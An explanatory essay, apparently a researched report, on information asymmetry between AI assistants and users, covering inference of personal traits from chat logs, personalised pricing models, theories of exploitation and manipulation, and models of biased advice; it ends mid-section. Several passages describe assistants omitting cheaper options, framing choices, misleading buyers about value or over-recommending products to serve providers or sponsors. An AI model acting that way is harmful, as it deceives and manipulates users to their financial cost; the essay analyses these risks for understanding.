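# Information asymmetry between AI systems and their users: mutual gain or exploitation

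## What can an AI system know that its user does not, and what counts as exploitation?

Information asymmetry occurs when one party to an interaction knows something relevant that the other does not. Economists have long studied it in dealings between people, such as shareholders and the managers who run their company. It now also arises between people and the AI systems they use to get advice or make bookings. Such a system may have access to months of a person's conversations, can compare far more offers than the person could, and follows instructions that the person has usually never seen. These advantages can help the system find things the person would have missed, but they can also help someone else take the person's money.

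People often confuse three separate questions about a trade involving an AI system: whether the system increases the total gain, who receives that gain, and whether the user reached the choice fairly, without deceit or undue pressure. A trade can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

Up to four parties are involved when someone uses an AI system. The *user* talks to the system, and the *provider* builds or runs it. A *seller* has something the user might buy, and a *sponsor* pays the provider to promote its product. One company can hold several of these roles. A seller who pays for promotion is also a sponsor, and Amazon runs both the Alexa+ assistant and a marketplace. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), the MIT AI Risk Repository's summary of a 2024 paper by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, includes among its risks assistants that influence users to benefit developers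 or third parties.

Here, software "knows" something if the information can change its output, whether or not the software has beliefs or intentions.

### Three kinds of advantage

Much of what a system knows about its user comes from the user. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. A quarter of those were about jobs or education, almost 12% about mood and mental state, and about 6% about wealth or salary. They then removed the messages in which people explicitly described themselves and had a language model guess personal traits of 1,057 volunteers from the remaining messages. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases, the model reached 0.86 for country,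 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.

Income, which a seller would want to know, was harder to infer. For 212 Indian participants, the score was 0.56 from chat histories and 0.62 from Google searches. Some of the model's apparent knowledge was also stereotype. It classified half of the women as men, often because they had asked technical questions, and placed no one aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket. The authors acknowledge that stronger models may recover more. But a seller can act on a wrong guess as easily as on a right one, and may charge more to a user whom the system mistakes for a rich American.

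Systems can also go beyond what people tell them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory (facts that a system extracts from a user's messages) from inference (conclusions that the user never stated). For example, when someone asks for help with a short sick-leave email, a model can plausibly guess their role at work and how they get on with their manager, even though they mentioned neither. In the study, 18 regular ChatGPT users reviewed 215 inferences drawn from their own chats and rated 77.2% as accurate. One said many of the patterns would have gone unnoticed in the raw logs. So a system can hold information about a person that the person lacks, although 18 people judging statements about their own character is thin evidence of how often this happens. Participants were fairly comfortable with the platform using an inference to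 improve the conversation (an average of 3.75 out of 5) but much less comfortable with advertisers using it (2.58).

People ordinarily consult someone who knows more than they do about the available options. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) describe a "delegated search" in which the user knows what she values and the AI knows which options exist, so neither could choose well alone. They propose treating the AI as a party with its own aims, which come from its training and are outside the user's control. In one of their examples, the AI gives only accurate information, but a rational user still gains nothing by asking because of how designers score the AI. If they reward answers that seem helpful at the time, the AI will tend to emphasize surprising features of an option, even unrepresentative ones.

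The provider also knows the system's instructions, who pays for placement, and how often the system gets things wrong. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* describes an invented user, Layla, whose assistant suggests boxing equipment before her first class. She wonders whether these are good products or just the advertised ones, tries to remember whether she ever let the assistant see her monthly budget, and buys the equipment anyway because she is short of time.

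Layla cannot observe whether the assistant is serving her, which economists call hidden action or "moral hazard". She also could not fully assess its quality before relying on it, which they call hidden information or "adverse selection". *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies these terms to AI and points out that the problem arises only when diverging interests are combined with information gaps. In the idealised economic model, a person who can see everything can write a contract that keeps an agent acting in that person's interests, even when the agent wants something else. If Layla could read the assistant's instructions and its advertising contracts, she would at least know how far to discount its praise of a pair of gloves.

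### A worked example

A buyer's *willingness to pay* is the highest price at which they would buy. The *surplus* from a trade is the gain it creates. The buyer's surplus is value minus price, and the seller's is price minus cost. The *baseline* is what the user would have had without the AI system, and *mutual gain* means both sides are better off than at the baseline.

Suppose a traveller searching on her own books a hotel room for $130. The room is worth $150 to her and costs the hotel $110 to provide, so each side gains $20. If an AI assistant instead finds her a room at the same hotel that is worth $200 to her and costs $120 to provide, the total gain doubles from $40 to $80. The price affects only how she and the hotel divide that $80.

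| Room and price | Traveller's gain | Hotel's gain | Compared with the old booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old room, $130 | $20 | $20 | Baseline |
| Better room, $130 | $70 | $10 | Hotel worse off |
| Better room, $160 | $40 | $40 | Both better off |
| Better room, $170 | $30 | $50 | Both better off |
| Better room, $190 | $10 | $70 | Traveller worse off |
| Better room, $210 | −$10 | $90 | Traveller loses outright |

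Any price between $140 and $180 leaves both sides better off than before. Between $180 and $200, the traveller does worse than she would have without the assistant, but better than if she had bought nothing. Above $200, she would have done better to stay at home. Whether a price counts as a mutual gain therefore depends on the baseline. A price of $190 is a mutual gain compared with no purchase, but a $10 loss for the traveller compared with the room she would have found by herself.

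She would pay $190 for the better room only if she no longer saw the old room at $130 as an option, because the old room is the better deal. The assistant might have left it out, or the hotel might have withdrawn it. She would pay $210 only if she believed something false about the better room, since it is not worth that much to her. She could know everything about both rooms and still pay $170 for the better one.

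Sponsorship narrows the range of prices that leave both the traveller and the hotel better off than before. If the hotel pays the provider $25 per booking, the price the hotel needs to beat its old deal rises from $140 to $165. With a payment of $40 or more, no price benefits both. The $80 is unchanged, but the provider now gets a large part of it.

If both rooms had the same price, the assistant would need to know only which one she prefers to recommend the better room. When the better room costs more, the assistant needs to know how much more she values it. She values it $50 more than the old room, so it is the better buy for any extra charge below $50. The old room costs $130, so the hotel can charge at most $180 for the better one before she goes back to her old room. If she no longer sees the old room as an option, the hotel can charge up to the full $200 that the better room is worth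 to her. The assistant can keep these figures from the hotel, but it cannot give good advice without some estimate of them.

Ichihashi (2018), in *Online Privacy and Information Disclosure by Consumers*, formally models this trade-off and illustrates it with a car buyer. A buyer who tells the salesperson about her tastes and way of life needs less searching and fewer test drives, but a salesperson who knows that she loves one particular car has little reason to lower its price. The seller in the model may even be able to estimate a value that the buyer cannot, by combining the buyer's data with knowledge of the products and of earlier customers. Varian (2009), in *Economic Aspects of Personal Privacy*, observes that consumers rationally want producers to have some kinds of information about them and not others. The traveller, however, wants to share and to hide the same number. Whether buyers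 benefit from personalised pricing, where sellers use data about people to charge them different prices, depends on further details of the market.

### How a deal can benefit the user and still be exploitative

This arithmetic doesn't settle whether $170 is a fair price. In moral philosophy, to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) separates harmful exploitation from a more puzzling kind that leaves both sides better off, which the philosopher Alan Wertheimer drew attention to. A hiker lost in the desert might pay a passer-by $1,000 for a bottle of water. She gains from the deal because she values her life at more than $1,000, but most people would say the seller took unfair advantage of her. Whether she gains or loses again depends on the baseline, since she is better off than she would be without a deal but worse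 off than if the price had been fair.

That requires some account of a fair deal. One test is an equal split of the surplus, which would give $160 in the hotel example, but few theorists now accept a test of this kind. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she receives 99.9% of the surplus from the water and the seller receives 0.1%, so the test implies that she exploits the seller.

Wertheimer himself proposed that the fair price is the one a good would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, free of information asymmetry and undue pressure. By this standard, the hotel's price can be much less fair than the table suggests. If several hotels had equally good rooms at a cost of $120, competition would push the price down towards $120. A traveller who paid $170 would be $10 better off than with her old booking but would still be paying well above the fair price. Because the old booking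 may itself have been overpriced, a provider can't show that its users got a fair deal by reporting how much they gained over what they did before.

A serious objection to Wertheimer's test is that gaps in information are often fair. Universities sell information, and nobody thinks that professors exploit their students merely by knowing more. By the same reasoning, a provider may charge for having built a good search tool. Fairness seems to depend on the size of the gap and where it came from, since a gap created by deception is plainly unfair and one created by hard-won expertise plainly is not. A system's knowledge about the options looks like expertise, but its knowledge about the user is a harder case because the user supplied it, generally to get help. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) criticizes personal agents on similar grounds for recommending more expensive options as the wealth they infer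 rises.

In 1661 John Locke argued that a merchant may sell corn for more in a town close to famine than in one with normal supplies, because the higher price is the market price there. But if anchors usually sell for £100, he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for one. By this rule, a hotel may raise its prices for everyone during a festival, but not just for a traveller whose messages show that she has missed the last train. The rule does not help where the market price is itself unfair, but it does identify what is distinctive about a seller who knows the individual buyer and can charge more when that buyer is desperate.

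Some philosophers think that unfairness is not enough for exploitation, since on demanding accounts of fairness nearly every trade is unfair to somebody. Benjamin Ferguson adds the condition that the party who gains must believe, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs the other. Software may have no beliefs, but providers and sellers do. Because the condition covers what they ought to believe, a provider that never checks whether its assistant quotes higher prices to desperate people could meet it without intending to exploit anyone.

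A provider might argue that it had no duty to offer an assistant, so offering one that leaves people better off cannot be worse than offering nothing. This argument relies on what philosophers call the non-worseness claim, that a deal cannot be worse than no deal if both sides benefit and consent, no outsider suffers, and the stronger party was free to walk away. Most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim because it would excuse people who sell generators at inflated prices after a disaster. But banning such deals can leave the vulnerable person with nothing. For AI systems, the claim's weak point is probably consent. A traveller who does not know that the hotel worked out its price from her own messages has agreed to the price, but it is less clear that she has agreed to being priced that way.

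### Manipulation

How the user came to agree is separate from the price. *Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving a person or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons. An assistant can manipulate a tired traveller without exploiting them, for example by tricking them into taking a better room at a low price. Exploitation can also occur without manipulation, as when the water seller in the desert overcharges but hides nothing.

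Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the main candidates. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Robert Noggle's definition is closer to trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, for instance by fixing the person's attention on something that hardly matters to the choice. Neither definition easily covers nagging, which is open and need not involve any falsehood, so other writers count some forms of pressure as manipulation too. An assistant could do any of these things, by leaving out the old room, going on at length about a swimming pool the traveller will never use, or asking her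 five times whether she is ready to book.

The hardest cases involve only true statements. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. *Steering* means shifting which option a user chooses by selecting, ordering or framing the options, and it often works this way. Some steering is unavoidable, because an assistant has to list some room first. Deliberate ordering can still be manipulative, though defenders of such "nudges" sometimes conclude that it cannot. The encyclopedia entry has a good analogy for this. Passengers on a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, having to list some room first does not excuse an assistant's provider for listing the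 $190 room first because the hotel paid for that position.

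## When does knowing what a user would pay leave the user better off?

Personalised pricing lets a hotel charge $200 to a traveller it knows would pay that much, but also offer a lower price to one who would pay only $130 and whose booking it would otherwise lose. Whether buyers gain overall therefore depends largely on what the seller learns and who decides what it learns.

The simplest case is a monopolist, a seller with no competitors. If it knows how values vary across buyers but not what each buyer would pay, it has to charge everyone the same price. A higher price brings in more per sale but drives away people who would still have paid more than the product costs to make. With the right data, the seller could offer those people a lower price without offering it to everyone, and both sides could gain.

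### Which splits of the surplus are possible

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out every split of the surplus that data on what buyers would pay could produce. In their leading example, equal numbers of buyers value a product at $1, $2 and $3. Each buyer wants one, and the product costs nothing to make. Suppose there are 18 buyers, six at each value.

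At a price of $1, all 18 people buy and the seller earns $18. At $2, 12 buy and it earns $24. At $3, only six buy and it earns $18. A seller that must set one price therefore charges $2. The six people willing to pay $3 gain $1 each, or $6 in total, while those willing to pay $2 break even and those willing to pay only $1 go without. Averaged over all 18 people, profit is $4/3 and buyer surplus is $1/3. The product is worth $36 to the 18 people together, so $6 of possible gain is lost.

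If the seller knows each person's exact value, it charges that amount. Everyone buys, so no worthwhile sale is lost, but the seller earns all $36 (an average of $2) and the buyers gain nothing.

Buyers can do much better when the seller has coarser information about them. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in a draft of the same paper, show how to sort buyers into groups. The low-price group contains all the $1 buyers and the same fraction of the $2 buyers as of the $3 buyers. That fraction is just large enough that the seller would earn as much from the group by charging $2 as by charging $1, which in this example makes it one half.

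| Group | Buyers worth $1 / $2 / $3 | Revenue at $1 | Revenue at $2 | Revenue at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-price group | 6 / 3 / 3 | $12 | $12 | $9 |
| Everyone else | 0 / 3 / 3 | $6 | $12 | $9 |

The seller charges the low-price group $1 and everyone else $2, and earns $24, the same as with a single price. But now all 18 people buy, so the remaining $12 goes to buyers. In the low-price group, the $2 buyers gain $3 in total and the $3 buyers gain $6. The three $3 buyers outside that group gain $3 in total. Average buyer surplus doubles to 2/3 of a dollar, and nobody pays more than the original price of $2.

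The $1 buyers still gain nothing, because they pay exactly what the product is worth to them. But their presence in the group helps the others by giving the seller a reason to charge $1. The tie between $1 and $2 is a minor weakness, because in a larger population, moving a few $3 buyers out of the low-price group would make $1 the better price there.

The general theorem sets three limits. Buyers cannot lose overall, because nobody pays more than the product is worth to her. The seller cannot earn less than it would with a single price, because it can always ignore the data. The two sides together cannot gain more than the product's total value minus its cost. Any split within those limits is possible for some way of grouping the buyers. In the example, the seller can earn anything from $24 to $36, and the buyers can get anything from zero to the rest of the $36. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note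 on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found an error in a secondary claim about whether one fixed price per group is always enough, but the error does not affect the theorem.

The possible splits include some that are bad for everybody. Suppose the seller instead sorts the 18 buyers into these three groups:

- six $1 buyers, two $2 buyers and four $3 buyers
- one $2 buyer and two $3 buyers
- three $2 buyers

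Within each group, the seller earns the same whichever member's value it sets as the price, so it always makes $24 in total. If it picks the lowest value in each group, the buyers gain $12. If it picks the highest, they gain nothing, and $12 of potential gains is lost. So even a complete list of the data a seller holds may not reveal whether its customers benefit. This case is unusual, since a seller is rarely indifferent between several prices, but it shows how little the theorem guarantees.

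A seller choosing for itself would want the exact values and the $36. Bergemann and colleagues consider an internet company that holds the data and decides how much to release. If it sells the data to producers, it has an incentive to sell as much as possible. If it wanted to help consumers, perhaps because of regulatory pressure or a longer-term business plan, it would release only the coarse grouping. The provider of an AI assistant could be in the same position. Even a benevolent provider would have trouble getting honest answers, because the grouping treats people with the same value differently, more or less at random, but puts everyone who claims a value of $1 in the low-price group. A $3 buyer would therefore do best to claim a value of $1.

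The intermediary also needs to know how values vary across buyers, but Tekdir (2026) points out in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown* that regulators and platforms usually know the range of values at most. If nobody values a product above $100, buyers can gain at most about $37 each on average, whatever the mix of buyers and however the seller groups them. They can reach that maximum without any grouping in a market where the seller earns the same from every price above a certain level and charges the lowest of those prices. How much buyers gain therefore depends heavily on who else is in the market as well as on data. *Consumer-Optimal Segmentation* (2024) shows that when the seller can also vary the product's quality, buyers do best with no grouping if demand responds strongly enough to price.

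### Data that only identify broad types of buyer

The buyer-friendly grouping takes careful design, and ordinary data sorts people more crudely. Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh (2025), in *Good Data and Bad Data*, model a seller that can learn a buyer's type, such as her location or credit history, though buyers of the same type still differ in what they would pay. They ask when more data is certain to help or certain to harm, whatever the seller already knows. Such a guarantee would be useful to a regulator, which often cannot see what a firm knows.

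For some common shapes of demand, more data always harms buyers and reduces the total gain to buyers and sellers. The economist Arthur Pigou found an early case in 1920, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose a museum has ten possible student visitors, whose values range evenly from $0 to $10, and 14 tourists, whose values range evenly from $0 to $14. Another visitor costs the museum nothing. Its best single price is $6, which brings in 12 visitors and $72. If it can tell students from tourists, it charges them $5 and $7 and earns $74. The students' surplus rises from $8 to $12.50, but the tourists' falls from $32 to $24.50, so visitors as a whole lose $3 while the museum gains $2. The total gain falls by $1 because the museum still sells 12 tickets, but one now goes to a student who values the visit at between $5 and $6 instead of a tourist who values it at between $6 and $7.

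Noisy data can also put people in the wrong group. In an example from Farboodi and colleagues, a third of the buyers whose type would have got them a lower price are charged the higher one instead. In their model, more data can still help buyers, for example when price cuts are much larger than price rises. But when a firm buys a demographic database and nobody designs the groups to help buyers, the result will probably be closer to the museum than to the $1, $2 and $3 example.

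### A field experiment on personalised prices

Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested personalised pricing at ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment service that had been charging small businesses $99 a month. In September 2015, they randomly assigned 7,867 prospective small-business customers to one of ten monthly prices between $19 and $399. Raising the price from $99 to $199 lowered the share who signed up only from 24% to 18%, so the company could have been charging much more.

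They then trained a model that used each business's answers on the registration form, such as its state and the benefits it offered employees, to predict how it would respond to price. The model's estimate of the best single price was $327, and its personalised prices ran from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. ZipRecruiter's managers were unwilling to charge more than $499, partly because they feared losing goodwill, so the researchers also calculated results with prices capped at $499. The predictions below are averages per prospective customer, including those who would not buy. Serving another customer costs almost nothing, so revenue is close to profit.

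| Pricing | Revenue | Customer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Single price of $327 | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalised, no cap | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalised, capped at $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Without a cap, personalised pricing raises profit by 19% and lowers total customer surplus by 25%. Customers lose about three times as many dollars as the company gains. Most customers do better, since 63% of the businesses would see a price below $327, but the minority with the highest willingness to pay loses enough to bring the total down. The businesses offered lower prices tended to be smaller, and personalised pricing comes out ahead on a measure of welfare that gives enough extra weight to the customers with the least surplus. With the cap, profit rises by 8% and customer surplus falls by only 2%, so the combined gain to the company and its customers is slightly larger than with a single price.

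The 25% figure is uncertain because about a quarter of the uncapped prices were above $399, the highest price in the experiment, and the model had to extrapolate how businesses would respond to them. A follow-up experiment that autumn tested the capped version on new customers. Revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at the old price of $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalised prices. Personalised pricing earned 10% more than the $249 price, but the evidence for a real difference is fairly weak (p = 0.069).

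Whether customers gain also depends on the baseline price. ZipRecruiter used to charge $99, and no personalised price in the follow-up was lower, so no customer got a better deal than before. Dubé and Misra use $327 as their baseline, reasoning that a maturing company would eventually have found its most profitable price anyway. That is reasonable for isolating the effect of personalisation, but the company actually raised its price to $249 and kept it there for years. Compared with that price, capped personalisation reduces customers' surplus by 11%.

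The researchers also simulated what would happen if the company could use only some of the registration answers to set prices. Every combination they tried left customers with less surplus than the single price did, and some left them with less than using all the answers did. A law that banned the use of certain kinds of data in personalised pricing could therefore leave customers worse off. Customers would have gained little by lying on the form, because ZipRecruiter also used their answers to find them suitable candidates.

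### Letting buyers choose what to reveal

Buyers might do better if they decided what the seller learns. An old objection, known as unravelling, is that buyers with the lowest values would reveal them to get a lower price. The seller would then expect anyone who stayed silent to have a higher value and would raise the price for silent buyers, giving the next-lowest group a reason to reveal too. Eventually all buyers would reveal their values and pay them in full.

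In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2020) model a buyer who can send the seller verified facts about what she would pay. The seller draws conclusions from whatever she leaves out. If she can reveal only everything or nothing, control over her data never helps her against a monopolist. It may hurt her, because one possible outcome is full unravelling, in which every buyer reveals her exact value, pays exactly that and gains nothing.

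But for the same reason, she has little cause to reveal everything if she can join a group that pays no more than her value. Buyers can form such groups by revealing only a range. Suppose buyers' values range evenly from $0 to $100 and the product costs nothing to make. The best single price is $50, which gives the seller an average of $25 per potential buyer and the buyers an average of $12.50. Now suppose each buyer can prove that her value lies between $50 and $100, $25 and $50, $12.50 and $25, and so on. For the group between $25 and $50, the seller's best price is $25. A price of $30 would bring in a fifth more from each sale, but a fifth of the group would stop buying, so revenue would fall. By the same reasoning, every group pays the lowest value in its range.

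People who value the product above $50 still pay $50. Those who value it below $50 used to go without, but can now buy at a price that leaves most of them with some gain. The average gain rises to $16.67 for buyers and $33.33 for the seller. A buyer cannot claim a range that excludes her true value, because the seller can check. If she sends some other range that includes it, the seller can assume her value is the highest in that range and price accordingly.

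An intermediary that knew each buyer's value and could commit to a way of grouping buyers could get them an average of $25 in this market while the seller still made $25. Voluntary disclosure gives buyers only a third of that possible improvement, but they don't have to trust an intermediary to choose the groups.

When sellers compete, buyers can benefit from disclosure even if they can only reveal everything or nothing to each seller. Suppose two hotels at opposite ends of a city each have costs of $100 a night. A traveller who doesn't mind where she stays can prove this to both, and each has to price close to $100 to win her. A traveller who would pay $60 extra to be near her conference does better to hide this from the hotel beside it. That hotel will suspect from her silence that she has a strong preference, but it can't tell how strong. Ali and colleagues find that, when preferences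 are symmetric and follow a fairly ordinary distribution, there is an outcome in which every type of buyer, including those who stay silent, does at least as well as without personalised pricing. This requires that buyers can share data with some firms and not others. A choice between allowing and refusing tracking may therefore be enough in a competitive market, but buyers facing a monopolist also need control over how much they reveal.

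These outcomes are possible, but so are worse ones in the same markets. For the better outcomes, buyers would have to settle on the same ranges, and someone would have to verify their claims. An AI assistant could perhaps do both, but if it revealed the most its user would pay while bargaining, the user would end up paying that amount.

Individual control is also limited because other people's data can reveal what a buyer would pay. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2021) models a data company that pays consumers for information and sells it to a producer. When people's preferences are similar, the company can predict one person's willingness to pay from everybody else's data. Her own data then adds little, so she can't demand much for it, and refusing to share barely protects her. As the number of consumers grows, the company ends up with the whole value of the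 information. The company doesn't always enable personalised pricing, though. When consumers look alike in advance, such pricing would reduce the total gain, so the company earns more by selling anonymous data. If the producer can also tailor its products, the company passes on what each person likes but not how much she would pay.

### Platforms that use data to find the best match

In these pricing models, the product is the same whatever the seller knows, but an assistant or a shopping platform also uses data to find the right product. *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2024) models a platform that does this well because it knows how much each user would value every seller's products, while users have only a rough idea. The platform shows each user one sponsored product, and sellers pay a lump sum to be eligible for that spot. The remaining shoppers buy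 directly from sellers' websites, where looking at more than one seller takes effort.

The platform matches people to products efficiently, and its users get higher quality for their money than people who buy direct. Users know that the platform recommends the product they would value most, so they don't look elsewhere. But this lets the platform steer them away from any seller that refuses to pay. Sellers have little choice but to pay, and the platform keeps most of the gain it creates.

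Shoppers who don't use the platform do worse. A platform user can always switch to the seller's own website, so a good offer there forces the seller to lower its prices on the platform too. Sellers therefore make their direct offers worse. A user who compared the platform's recommendation with the same seller's website would see a better deal on the platform, but part of the difference would exist only because the platform had led the seller to worsen its website offer.

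Bergemann and Bonatti then consider better-informed users. If users knew exactly how much they valued each product, products and prices would stay the same, but the platform could not charge sellers as much because it could no longer steer users away from their favourite sellers. If the platform also showed users every seller's direct prices, sellers would have to compete, and prices would fall on and off the platform. The platform's fees would fall too, so it has no reason to volunteer this information.

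Privacy can also help users without making the match worse. Suppose the platform groups together users who rank the sellers in the same order, and sellers never learn how much any individual would pay. Users still see the right seller, and their surplus rises. In the hotel example, this would be like an assistant telling hotels which one the traveller prefers, but not that she would pay $50 more for the better room.

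### What if buyers misjudge their own values?

The pricing models assume that buyers want one unit each and cannot resell it, and that the seller always picks the most profitable price. They also count a dollar of surplus the same whether it goes to a rich buyer or a poor one. The most important assumption for AI systems is that buyers know what the product is worth to them. Bergemann and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and Ali and colleagues build it into their model.

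Relaxing this assumption can make data sharing look better. In the model of social data, people with only a rough idea of their own tastes learn from the choices of others, and what they learn can outweigh the harm from higher prices. In the platform model, users learn the true value of the product they see advertised, because the platform hides the alternatives but does not lie about what it recommends. But buyers and sellers may both be uncertain of the true value. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows that two AI agents with the same rule for splitting the surplus can fail to agree on a price just because the seller's agent estimates a higher value than the buyer's agent does.

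Buyers can do much worse if the system can mislead them. The theorem's guarantee that buyers as a whole never end up below zero holds only if each of them refuses to pay more than the product is worth to her. If an assistant convinces all 18 buyers in the earlier example that the product is worth $3, the seller charges $3 and everyone buys. The seller earns $54 from sales that are worth only $36 in total to the buyers, who lose $18.

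## When can a user rely on advice from a better-informed system with other interests?

The 18 buyers lose $18 only because they believe whatever the assistant tells them. A buyer who knows that the provider profits from her purchase would be more sceptical. Economic models of advice usually assume that users know what the adviser wants and allow for it. How much useful information still gets through depends largely on whether the provider can commit in advance to a rule for what its system tells people, and on whether users can turn to a competitor.

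### Advice without commitment

*Cheap talk* is advice that takes no effort or money to give, from an adviser who is free to lie. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows a fact the user does not and sends her a message about it. The user then makes a decision that affects them both.

Suppose a user asks an assistant how much cloud storage to buy. She thinks the right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 terabyte, but the assistant can work it out from her files. The assistant's provider sells the storage and would always like her to buy 0.1 terabytes more than she needs, but not far more, because a plan that is much too big would annoy her. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the amount she buys and its ideal amount.

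If the user believed the assistant's figures, the provider would have it report 0.6 when she needed 0.5. If she subtracted 0.1 from every figure, the provider would have it add 0.2. So she cannot rely on an exact figure.

She can rely on a vaguer message, though. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare works through the algebra. Suppose the assistant tells her only whether her need is below or above 0.3. Her best guess is the middle of the range she is given, so she buys 0.15 if her need is below 0.3 and 0.65 if it is above. When her need is exactly 0.3, the provider's ideal sale is 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. The provider's ideal is closer to 0.15 for any smaller need and to 0.65 for any larger one, so the provider gains nothing by misleading her.

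A cut at 0.5 would not work. She would buy either 0.25 or 0.75, and if she needed 0.45, the provider would rather sell her 0.75, so the assistant would exaggerate. With the lower cut, "above" covers such a wide range that exaggerating would make her buy more than even the provider wants. In general, the cut is at 1/2 minus twice the bias.

A third message would require a third range, and each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Three ranges would need widths of more than 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which do not fit between 0 and 1. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, gives the general condition that *n* messages are possible only if 1/*n* is greater than 2(*n* − 1) times the bias. A bias of 0.1 allows two messages, 0.05 allows three and 0.01 allows seven. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the assistant cannot tell her anything she has reason to believe.

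In the storage example, the two-message advice cuts the user's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031. The provider's average loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if the assistant always reported her exact need and she believed it. Both would therefore be better off if the provider could bind itself to honesty. With a bias this small, a user who believed every exaggerated figure would also do better than one who rightly distrusted them, since she would buy at most 0.1 terabytes too much and lose at most 0.01. But she would have no protection if the bias turned out to be large.

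These are the best outcomes that cheap talk allows. There is always another equilibrium in which the assistant's messages mean nothing and the user ignores them. Sobel and Crawford show that, under some further assumptions, both sides expect to do better in the most informative equilibrium, and that this equilibrium becomes better for the user as the two sides' interests move closer together. The model also assumes that the user knows the size of the assistant's bias, which few users of an AI assistant could state.

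### Advice under a rule chosen in advance

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies an adviser who openly chooses a rule for what to reveal and cannot then distort or hide the result. In its example, a prosecutor chooses what investigation to run but must by law report the full outcome to the judge. An AI provider may be able to commit itself in this way to some extent, because a deployed model answers everyone using the same fixed weights and outsiders can test it.

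The same mathematics applies to a product that suits 30% of users. Suppose it sells for $10, costs the provider $4 to make, and is worth $20 to the users it suits and nothing to the rest. A user will buy if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that it suits her. Without advice she puts the chance at 30% and doesn't buy.

The product suits 30 of every 100 users, and the provider's assistant can tell which ones. If it recommends the product only to those 30, only they buy. The provider can double its sales by having the assistant also recommend the product to 30 of the other 70. Each user who gets a recommendation then has a 50% chance of a good fit, which is just enough for her to buy.

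| Rule, per 100 users | Buyers | Users' gain | Provider's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Recommend only to users it suits | 30 | $300 | $180 | $480 |
| Recommend to 30 others as well | 60 | $0 | $360 | $360 |

Under the provider's preferred rule, 30 buyers gain $10 each and 30 lose $10 each, so users as a whole do no better than they would without advice. The combined gain to users and the provider is still higher than without advice, but the provider gets all of it. Everyone knows the rule and knows that half the recommendations are bad, so this is not manipulation if manipulation means hidden influence.

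In both the product and storage models, advice is most reliable when it goes against the provider's interest. The assistant recommends the product to everyone it suits, so users can fully trust it when it does not recommend the product. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that when a user takes the action the adviser likes least, she can be certain it is the right one. Similarly, in the storage example, "below 0.3" is more precise than "above 0.3".

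Without commitment, the provider would have its assistant recommend the product to everyone, so users would ignore the recommendations and nobody would buy. The ability to commit is therefore worth $360 to the provider and nothing to users. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that, in this model, bringing the two sides' interests closer can reduce how much the adviser reveals.

Users can do somewhat better when they face several related decisions. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a user who faces a series of yes-or-no choices, such as which add-ons to buy with a phone. She wants to get as many right as possible, while the provider wants as many yeses as possible. The paper proves that, under the rule that is best for the provider, advice can prevent at most half of the mistakes she would have made alone. Since she can expect to get at least half the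 choices right without help, advice can multiply her number of correct choices by at most 3/2.

That is an upper limit, and she may gain nothing. If the facts about which add-ons suit her are unrelated, the provider can oversell each add-on separately, just like the $10 product. She can gain only if the facts are related, because overselling one add-on may then reveal something about another. In an example with six related facts, she makes about 26% more correct choices (39/31 of her original score).

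### Several advisers with different interests

Competition between advisers could help users more than these limits suggest. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a user can do about as well with several biased advisers as with one that fully shares her goals, if the advisers' biases offset one another.

One example is a doctor who consults medical AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug, so none of the systems shares the doctor's goals. But each drug has only one manufacturer, so if all the relevant companies take part, their preferences for particular drugs cancel out when averaged, leaving the doctor's own goal of choosing the best treatment.

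In general, some weighted average of the providers' objectives, with no negative weights, has to be close to the user's own objective. The user does not need to know the weights, and adding a constant to the average makes no difference. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the providers' objectives, so the user's objective must lie in or near it. Collina and colleagues write ε for the largest gap between the best average and the user's objective, across every choice she might make and every state of the world.

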